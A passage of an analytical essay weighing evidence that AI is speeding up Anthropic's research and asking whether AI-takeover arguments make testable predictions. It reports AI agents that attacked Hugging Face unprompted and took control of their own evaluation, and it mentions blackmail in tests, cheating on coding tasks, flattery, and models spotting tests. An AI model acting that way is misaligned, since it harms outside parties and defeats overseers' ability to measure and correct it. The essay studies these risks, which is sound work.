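still climbing at the same rate: 3.7 years' worth

METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had recently increased further, which supports the view that progress is accelerating. It listed this among the reasons its estimate might be too low.

A third possibility is a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz acknowledges that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in spring 2026, was unusually good and that progress then continued at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic's earlier system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's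 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got 1.9 mainly because it added newer models. So the case against a single jump depends heavily on a few models that nobody outside Anthropic could test.

AECI also measures only work that a program or a language model can grade, and METR limits its conclusion to these "well-specified tasks". METR warns that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Choosing which experiment to run next is one of the messier tasks, and AI would have to get better at it for an intelligence explosion to happen.

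### What made progress faster?

A company can speed up without help from AI by buying more chips, hiring more people or copying its competitors' ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But developers also use compute for experiments, and a team with more of it can try more ideas. METR looked at experiment compute too, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

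If growth in training compute did not accelerate, research must have accelerated by more than the total. Davidson and Houlden, in their model of a software intelligence explosion, attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. If the compute half carried on as before, then:

total pace = ½ + ½ × software pace

Software progress must have become three times as fast for the total to reach 2. It would have to be 1.6 times as fast for a total of 1.3, and five times as fast for a total of 3. This helps explain why METR, before it saw the evidence, thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Its staff still disagree about what the evidence means, though most of those who worked on the project accept the doubling.

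METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It based this estimate on interviews, surveys and internal data, and on the fact that growth in training compute did not offer a better explanation. It did not compare teams with and without AI. METR also thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and Anthropic attributed the jump at Mythos Preview to human efforts. So AI's share must have grown during the year, and the 1.9 figure covers some months in which AI was not the main cause.

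Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

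Still, the polls are easier to reconcile with a doubling than they seem. In the formula that gives labour and compute equal weight, multiplying labour by 12 with compute unchanged multiplies research effort by 3.5 if the elasticity of substitution is 1, but by only 1.8 if it is 0.5. Employees might be right about their own work even if progress only doubles. They might also be exaggerating, and we can't tell from the polls which is true.

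### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could then disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

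Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

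Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public was given a conclusion without the evidence for it. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but wants fewer redactions and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

McCandlish's reason for the redactions is plausible and would apply whichever way the hidden evidence pointed, so the redactions are not evidence for or against an explosion. But they should limit how far readers update, because readers have only METR's judgment that the data are convincing. That is weaker evidence than the data themselves, since METR could be mistaken. METR adds that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to fit it together.

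### Twice as fast, or not quite?

A twofold speed-up matters in practice at Anthropic because its safety policy treats a large AI-driven acceleration of research as a warning sign. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reported no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. Mowshowitz reports that the card gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Six weeks later, METR put the speed-up at "around twice".

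The two statements can both be true, because METR's doubling includes every cause and Anthropic's test concerns AI alone. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI by itself has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. The ends of METR's range give very different answers:

| Total pace | Pace with AI's share of the increase only |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
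| 3 | 2.6 |

METR also had scores from models that finished training around the time of the system card or after it. So the September finding could have been right when Anthropic made it and out of date by the end of October.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is harder to defend. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two. It described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

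The errors are too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.4. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who had compared Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views and now works at METR, went further after reading the full assessment of Anthropic's pace. She thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its policy.

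### How much of the research AI does

Other measurements concern automation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on how an AI system judges the importance of AI's work.

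Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But many curves fit two figures. A straight line through them puts the share at about 51 per cent in February 2027 and about 76 per cent in August. An S-shaped curve, along which the odds grow by a constant factor, puts it at about 92 per cent in February. The share might also stall at 40 per cent if the remaining work is much harder.

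A high share also says surprisingly little about speed. If AI systems took over 26 per cent of the work and did it instantly, the other 74 per cent would take as long as before:

speed-up = 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

To double the pace of research on their own, AIs would have to do half of the work instantly. So if the pace at Anthropic has doubled, AI must also be speeding up work that people lead. METR's interviews support this. Staff said that research was faster mainly because AI assisted them and that fully autonomous work contributed less, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

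OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security, over half of the system's successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. A system that needs help that often may save a researcher a lot of time or very little, depending on how long the help takes. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

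The amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) argued that this implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and that code was no more verbose. Some of his colleagues disagree with the note.

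Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned whether more code means more research. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on code and half on other work, and her projects always need the two in fixed proportions. Even if code became instant, she could finish only twice as many projects, so she would merge only twice as much useful code. An eightfold increase in merged code means that the proportions have changed. She may be using extra code to replace other work, which would support Kwa's conclusion, or she may be merging code that she would once not have bothered to write. One commenter on Kwa's post described the second situation, saying that his team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

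People have a poor record of estimating how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a doubtful framing. The same month, METR (2026) published its own survey, in which people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew that such impressions had been far from measured productivity before.

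A controlled trial would be better evidence, but AI has become too popular for a reliable one. METR (2026) timed software developers on tasks with and without AI. Among 47 newly recruited developers, the estimated speedup was only 4 per cent, and the confidence interval included zero. But the experiment may have missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most, so the true effect could be much larger. METR concluded that the tools of late 2025 probably did speed developers up, but that its trial could not show by how much.

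The survey's respondents also thought that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold in March 2027. The rise they expected in the second year was smaller than the one they reported for the first. Few believers in an explosion would expect the gains to shrink, although these figures are only impressions and guesses.

### What outsiders can see

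Public indices show less acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The trend since September 2024 is about 14 points a year. The best public models were therefore improving only slightly faster than before in the year when Anthropic's own pace is supposed to have doubled.

Anthropic's unreleased models explain part of the difference. Anthropic may also have been catching up. METR lists reasons to think that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, and a company that returns to a normal pace after a slow period will seem to accelerate.

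Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found a related effect in the revenue of frontier AI companies. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, which looks like an acceleration. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold throughout, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. A made-up example shows how this works. One company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold:

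| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower company | 10 | 35 | 122.5 | 429 |
| Faster company | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 11 | 45 | 222.5 | 1,429 |
| Growth of the total | | 4.1-fold | 4.9-fold | 6.4-fold |

The total accelerates every year, even though neither company does. Similarly, when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one, the record benchmark score starts to rise more steeply, even if neither developer has sped up. METR avoided this problem by studying one company, but it doesn't know whether its result holds for the others.

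The public data also include an earlier acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and has risen at a fairly steady rate since. AI systems were doing little AI research in early 2024, so the more likely cause is that developers had learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pace of progress can therefore nearly double for reasons other than AI doing AI research, and then stay at its new level.

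Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to the data. Two of the options are a straight line with a single break and a quadratic:

y = a + b × t + c × t²

Here y is capability, t is time, and a, b and c are constants. The slope is b + 2c × t, so if c is above zero, progress keeps accelerating, which is a mild form of what believers in an explosion expect. A broken line represents a lasting speed-up. Over a short period, both curves can fit the data from the same few models almost equally well.

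METR's time horizons have no top score, but METR has too few long tasks to measure a change in the doubling time just when one would be most informative. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR expanded its set of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026. A few months later, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Solving one more of the 31 long tasks raises the success rate on them by about 3 percentage points, so luck with a handful of tasks can make a trend look faster or slower.

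### Two readings

Believers in an explosion can point out that models are more capable than a year ago, that they lead more of the research, and that research has sped up. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times. If AI has doubled the pace of research while leading only a quarter of the work, it might speed research up much more once it leads all the work.

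Some of the believers' forecasts have also done well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz thinks the doubling is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whose authors imagined algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026. (Algorithmic progress and scores on an index are different measures, so the comparison is rough.)

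In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion. According to the magazine Exame, they mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. That would be a major change, but it doesn't require an explosion. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a time horizon that doubled every four months would reach about 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or ten months of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and 2025, it would still reach about six weeks. Both are steady trends, so someone who doubts that progress will accelerate at all can agree with much of this forecast.

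The strongest sceptical reading is that AI is useful in research but there is no clear sign of growing acceleration. In his September 2026 essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This suggests that scores can rise on well-specified tests while the harder parts of research improve slowly. Naam wrote before METR published its findings, so he could not take the unreleased models into account. But METR's main measure covers the kind of task on which he would expect progress anyway.

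Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with a doubling. As a simple illustration, suppose that every improvement made by people enables AI to add another half as large, which enables AI to add half of that, and so on:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

The total is twice what people would have achieved alone, but each round is smaller than the last, and progress would slow again if people stopped contributing. In Burtsev's terms, R is one half. A doubling of the pace therefore doesn't show that R has passed 1, or even that it is close. Believers can answer that R should rise as models improve. To support that, they would need to measure R in successive generations of models, and Anthropic probably redacted any data that would help.

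### How far the evidence should move anyone

The data provide the strongest evidence for automation, at least in programming. They are reasonable evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that it extends to the whole industry. They provide almost no evidence about whether the speed-up will keep growing.

Taken literally, METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would make an unchanged pace thousands of times less likely than a doubled one. But the interval covers chance variation in the scores, and METR got estimates as low as 1.1 by changing the analysis. A rough judgement is safer. The outcome to be explained is that an outside group with good access finds the pace roughly doubled and thinks AI is the main cause. One could give it these probabilities:

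| If the truth is that | Probability of such a finding |
|---|---|
| AI has not noticeably sped up progress | 0.15 |
| AI has sped up progress, but the gain will level off | 0.5 |
| An explosion is beginning | 0.6 |

The first figure is fairly high because the pace nearly doubled in 2024 without much help from AI, and because METR had to guess at causes. The last figure is slightly above the second because METR found no clear bottleneck and some signs of further acceleration, which would be less surprising in an explosion.

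On these figures, the likelihood ratio for a speed-up that levels off against no speed-up is 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3, which is 5 decibans. The ratio for an explosion against a speed-up that levels off is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which is less than one deciban and so, in Good's view, too small for people to notice. Someone who gave more weight to the absence of bottlenecks might put this second ratio at 1.5. With that ratio, a person who had considered only those two possibilities, and had given an explosion a 20 per cent chance, should raise it to 27 per cent.

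## Do accounts of AI takeover make testable predictions?

For an intelligence explosion to lead to AI takeover, the AI systems would also have to pursue goals that conflict with human wishes, and win the resulting conflict. The best-known argument that both would happen is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In November of that year, the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, replied with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which calls the book's method closer to theology than to science.

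A LessWrong commentator who writes as S.K. answered the essay point by point and summarised the book chapter by chapter. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence gave humans their power over the world, and a machine could steer events better than we do without having anything like a human mind.
2. Developers can't read a system's motives from its inner workings.
3. Training rewards behaviour, so a system's goals will at best resemble what earned rewards, which may differ from what the developers had in mind.
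4. Hardly any of the goals that could result are compatible with human flourishing, so a superintelligent AI would come into conflict with us.
5. The AI would win.
6. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares state the fourth step very firmly, writing that the AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". They are much less definite about how the AI would win. A third of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, but a real AI might choose another strategy.

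Barnett and colleagues want evidence from existing models that training produces the motives the book describes, or at least testable predictions about those models. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence, but they consider a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it only makes predictions about superintelligent systems. Their other complaint resembles Popper's about Marxism. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then argued that their theory had always been compatible with both.

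Their essay makes a second charge, which is hard to reconcile with the first. They write that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely, if ever, happens. If the theory does predict such plots, it is testable and its prediction has mostly failed. S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing from such a plot. Both sides then expect few plots from current systems, so the lack of plots is hardly evidence either way.

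### Six cases and some cookies

In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by real AI systems. These include blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour, and that it contradicts the theory that making AIs nice is easy.

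Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is human. They note that Hitler was human, and they think "human drives" explain the list better than alien ones. S.K. disagrees, pointing out that Grok had been instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims before the episode. Almost no ordinary human, S.K. argues, would respond to that instruction by playing MechaHitler.

Each side compares the theory with a different alternative. The six cases favour "alien drives" over "making AIs nice is easy", but they favour it much less strongly over "human drives". One reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the question of whether AIs' drives are human or alien was a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could be disastrous too. That argument makes the case for takeover harder to refute, but it also removes a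 prediction. If neither human nor alien motives would count against the theory, only the amount of misbehaviour can.

If the six cases support the theory, their absence would have counted against it. Suppose misbehaviour on this scale had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if training produces alien drives and a 30 per cent chance if making AIs nice is easy. Its appearance would favour alien drives by a factor of 3 (0.9/0.3), and its absence would have favoured easy niceness by a factor of 7 (0.7/0.1). Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also write that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, since developers trained it to sound friendly. Restraint can still be stronger evidence than friendly talk, because it is harder to train for situations nobody foresaw. But they would need to say beforehand how much restraint would lower their confidence.

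Barnett and colleagues compare this to distrusting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, and one could claim that most possible reasons for sharing cookies are not generous. Since a poisoner and a kind colleague would both hand out cookies, the cookies don't change the odds. We trust the coworker because we know from long experience that poisoners are rare. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI, so we can't use the example to decide what odds to start from.

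Yudkowsky and Soares base their starting odds largely on evolution. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and they think AI goals will be just as hard to foresee. Barnett and colleagues object that selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. answers that societies have also condemned extramarital sex, but with less success.

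Researchers can test whether upbringing or evolution is the better comparison. They could train a model to behave well in certain situations, have both sides predict its behaviour in very different ones, and check the predictions. If upbringing is the better guide, both sides should be able to predict the model's behaviour well from its training data. If evolution is, the model should often have learned some substitute that nobody had in mind. So at least one of the book's central premises makes predictions about existing models.

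### Can the end be clearer than the middle?

Yudkowsky usually answers complaints about missing predictions by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them, just as you can predict that you will lose to a much stronger chess player without predicting the moves. Critics reply that the path is usually easier to forecast than the endpoint. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where telescopes will find it next week, and someone who forecasts the climate of 2100 will also have forecasts for 2040 and 2070. A theory that justifies near certainty about the end should also make some predictions about the years before it.

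An outcome can sometimes be easier to predict than its timing. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of surviving for an hour, or about one in a billion billion. We can therefore be far more certain that it will decay within the hour than about the minute in which it will decay. But we can make this prediction only because physicists measured the half-life by watching many such atoms. The same half-life gives the atom a 50 per cent chance of decaying in the first minute, and anyone can check that figure within minutes on a larger sample.

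Flight is a better example for defenders of these accounts. People could infer from birds that flight was possible centuries before anyone knew what a working aeroplane would look like. Similarly, human brains show that intelligence is possible, and it would be odd if nothing more intelligent could exist. This is a good argument that superintelligence could exist and might be dangerous, but much more argument is needed to show that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

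A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the book by saying that logical arguments are evidence too. Some dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, and when researchers produce it in the laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. We can learn from an argument without a new observation, but its conclusion can't be more certain than its premises allow. Several of the book's premises concern how networks learn, which people can observe now, so it is fair to ask for predictions about those premises, though not for the date of a takeover or the AI's plan.

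Anyone who became more confident of an AI takeover after seeing what language models do has implied that their theory makes at least some testable predictions. The change in confidence is justified only if the theory predicted something about those models.

### Is a takeover like a game of chess?

Predicting a win from skill requires a known goal, a relevant record, and skill that outweighs the opponent's other advantages.

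We know that a chess program tries to win, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can know a superintelligent AI's goals. They therefore need a claim about nearly all possible goals. The usual one is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources and continued operation can become useful to a system in this way. But they say this depends on the system and its constraints, and doesn't imply that every capable AI must seek power. For instance, an AI whose only goal is to finish today's task has little use for control of the world next year.

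AI systems have never fought a conflict with humanity, so people can only guess how much skill would affect the outcome. In Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the security specialist Zack Korman says that humanity could "easily, trivially" defeat a data centre full of Einsteins. He suggests that a president could order drone strikes on AI systems if a company lost control of them. Liron Shapira, the debate's host, claims that a billion minds running at ten times human speed could take over the world.

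A takeover might also differ from a game of chess, which has two players with opposed interests and a rule for who has won. Many AI systems could exist, with different owners and aims, and some of them could be helping people. "Winning" could mean getting more resources than humans have, or that everyone dies. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence as separate outcomes, each needing its own argument. People live all over the planet, so an argument for extinction must explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere.

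The chess argument works if we assume that an AI is far better than people at everything that matters in a conflict, including acquiring resources, that its goal requires defeating us, and that no equally capable system is on our side. We should then expect it to win, even if we can't say how. But these assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The comparison with chess is a good answer to "how could it possibly beat us?", but it gives no reason to believe that such a contest will take place.

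### What detail costs

Critics often ask for a detailed account of how an AI would take over, but each added detail makes an account less likely to come true. Suppose a story has five necessary steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 if the earlier ones have happened:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Every step is likely, but the whole story probably won't happen. Now suppose there are three independent routes to a takeover, each with a probability of 0.33. The probability that at least one succeeds is

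1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.70

"Some route will work" is therefore about twice as likely as any particular story, but it is harder to test. If events rule out one step of the first story, that story is finished, while the general claim falls only to 0.55:

| Claim | Probability at first | After a step of the first story fails |
|---|---|---|
| The first story happens | 0.33 | 0 |
| At least one of the three happens | 0.70 | 0.55 |

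Real routes are unlikely to be independent. They might all require an AI that wants control and can hide this from its developers. If the three stories share their first two steps and differ only in the last three, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.64 × (1 − 0.488³), or about 0.57. If either shared step fails, all three stories fail. People who claim that some route will work can therefore make their claim much easier to test by naming the steps every route needs.

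Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic too. They can lower the same story's probability to 0.11 just by splitting it into ten steps and still giving each step a probability of 0.8. Splitting a step in two should make each half more likely, here about 0.89.

Evidence for a single step raises the probability of the whole story only slightly. If an experiment proved that one of the five steps would happen, that probability would rise from 0.33 to 0.41. Sienicki and Sienicki write that each transition needs its own argument, and that support for one does not automatically carry over to the whole pathway.

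In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely option for the scenario's main points, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned, and then filled in details that they thought were unlikely. He recalls giving the AIs' goals in the scenario a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. If real AIs turn out to have other goals, that will hardly count against the co-authors' views. Anyone grading such a scenario therefore needs to know which parts its writers thought were likely.

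### What takeover claims forbid

| What the claim is about | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| How an AI with certain goals would act | A capable AI with a long-term goal will gather resources and resist shutdown | Capable systems pursue long-term goals, yet leave spare resources alone and accept shutdown |
| How existing models behave | Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly | Penalised models stop cheating, even in tests they can't recognise |
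| Only the final event | Superintelligent AI will kill everyone | People live alongside superintelligent AI for a long time |

The claim about long-term goals is conditional, so it is easy to defend against contrary evidence. If a model accepts shutdown, someone who believes the claim can say that the model didn't really have a long-term goal. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree, before seeing how a model reacts to shutdown, on how to tell whether it has such a goal.

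The claim that a superintelligence would take over can't be proved false until somebody builds one. Even then, a believer could say for years that the AI was waiting for an opportunity, so the claim also needs a time limit.

Claims about existing models are the easiest to check, and they bear on the dispute over whether developers get only one try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, as Microsoft can today. They say people will use that period to find and fix problems, and that this is how language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to young dragons that will burn their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow.

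Each new generation of models is a small version of the jump in capability that worries people who warn of AI takeover. Developers could develop safety methods on one generation, apply them unchanged to the next, and count the failures. If the methods kept working for several generations, that would count against the idea that lessons from weaker models do not carry over to stronger ones, while failure every time would support it. Neither result would settle what happens at the jump these people fear.

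According to S.K., leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them, so a believer could dismiss a good result from any such test. Testers can partly answer this objection by measuring how often their tests catch known faults. Suppose they train hidden faults into ten models and the tests catch nine of them. A faulty model then has roughly a 10 per cent chance of passing. If sound models nearly always pass, a sound model is about 10 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. That ratio will be too high if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones.

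### What the incidents of 2026 confirm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the agents ended up in full control of their own evaluation.

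The incident confirms that AI agents will sometimes take serious, unauthorised actions to get a high score, and that large numbers of them can work together while doing so. It doesn't show that they wanted power for any further purpose. The introduction to Christiano's lectures (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says the attack unfolded almost exactly as a takeover attempt would. The main differences it notes are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

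Several camps can claim to have predicted something like this attack. In a 2016 paper, Christiano, Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic) and others warned about systems that satisfy a badly specified reward in ways their designers did not intend. Mowshowitz points out that the attack also fits Yudkowsky's well-known style of reasoning, since the best way to succeed at a very hard task may be to take over the grading. But eight months before the attack, Barnett and colleagues had also listed "reward hacking" (getting a high score by unintended means) among the most plausible risks.

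The incident therefore does little to separate the book from its critics. Suppose someone had asked in 2025 how likely it was that AI agents would attack an outside company unprompted within a year. These answers are invented, but they seem reasonable:

- someone who thought training reliably makes AI systems do what developers want: 2 per cent
- someone who expected reward hacking but no takeover: 10 per cent
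- someone who expected a takeover eventually: 15 per cent

The attack is 7.5 times as likely under the third view as under the first, which is almost 9 decibans of evidence. It is only 1.5 times as likely under the third view as under the second, which is less than 2 decibans.

These people disagree about whether a similar incident with a far more capable model would grow until nobody could stop it. Christiano thinks recovery could be hard. Mowshowitz agrees that the incident could keep growing but suspects that many people don't believe it. He also lists ways it might end well. The AI might stop once it had its reward, or avoid the attempt because of the risk, or people might notice in time. Korman expects security failures to give humanity plenty of chances to learn and fight back.

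One could track how long people take to discover and stop each incident. In this case the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. Such delays should shrink as companies gain experience if Korman is right, and tend to grow as models become more capable if Christiano is right, but one incident can't show which way the trend is going.

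### A forecast with a deadline

Christiano had long expected AI to take off gradually and believed that people could make it safe (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave three public lectures in Toronto in a personal capacity. He began the first by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells's *Driverless* (2026) dates that lecture to 9 November, so the three years end on 9 November 2029.

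Christiano also defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and running things as humans do today, with anyone who tried to stop them being as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. That definition is a better basis for a forecast than "losing control". After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Someone asked in reply whether we might already have lost control three months earlier. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when AI systems gain some capability, when human decisions stop mattering, when the takeover is visible, and when everyone is dead. People might not notice when their decisions stop mattering, so a forecast of that point is very hard to score.

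Christiano gave no figure for the three years. He said nobody has a quantitative model of this risk, or a set of similar past events, so any number is one person's opinion. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip", though he hoped for better.

Christiano was more specific about the next year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives his estimate as a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, if development doesn't slow down. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the risk of a takeover in that time looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turns this into a single figure, but Christiano was describing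 the rough size of the risk.

The table compares his estimates with those of an imaginary sceptic. The 40 per cent is only a guess at what "high risk" means.

| Forecast | Christiano | Sceptic | Evidence against Christiano if it does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by November 2027 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5 decibans |
| Superintelligence by November 2027, without a slowdown | 33% | 1% | 1.7 decibans |
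| Takeover by November 2029 | 40% | 1% | 2.2 decibans |

Three years without an AI takeover would therefore count only slightly against Christiano's estimates. (The rows overlap, so we can't add them up.) He also wants developers to slow down, and if they do, nobody will find out whether his estimates for full-speed development were right.

His expectations about research are more useful. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and that something similar could happen in machine learning. He also expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. If he gave a 60 per cent chance to a comparable surge in machine learning by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gave it 10 per cent, the absence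 of a surge would provide 3.5 decibans of evidence against his view, more than three years without a takeover would. A surge would provide almost 8 decibans in favour of his view.

Christiano said that METR's findings had made him expect faster progress. OpenAI then published research on its own models and found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones. This is some evidence against an industry-wide acceleration, though it might also mean that Anthropic is ahead.

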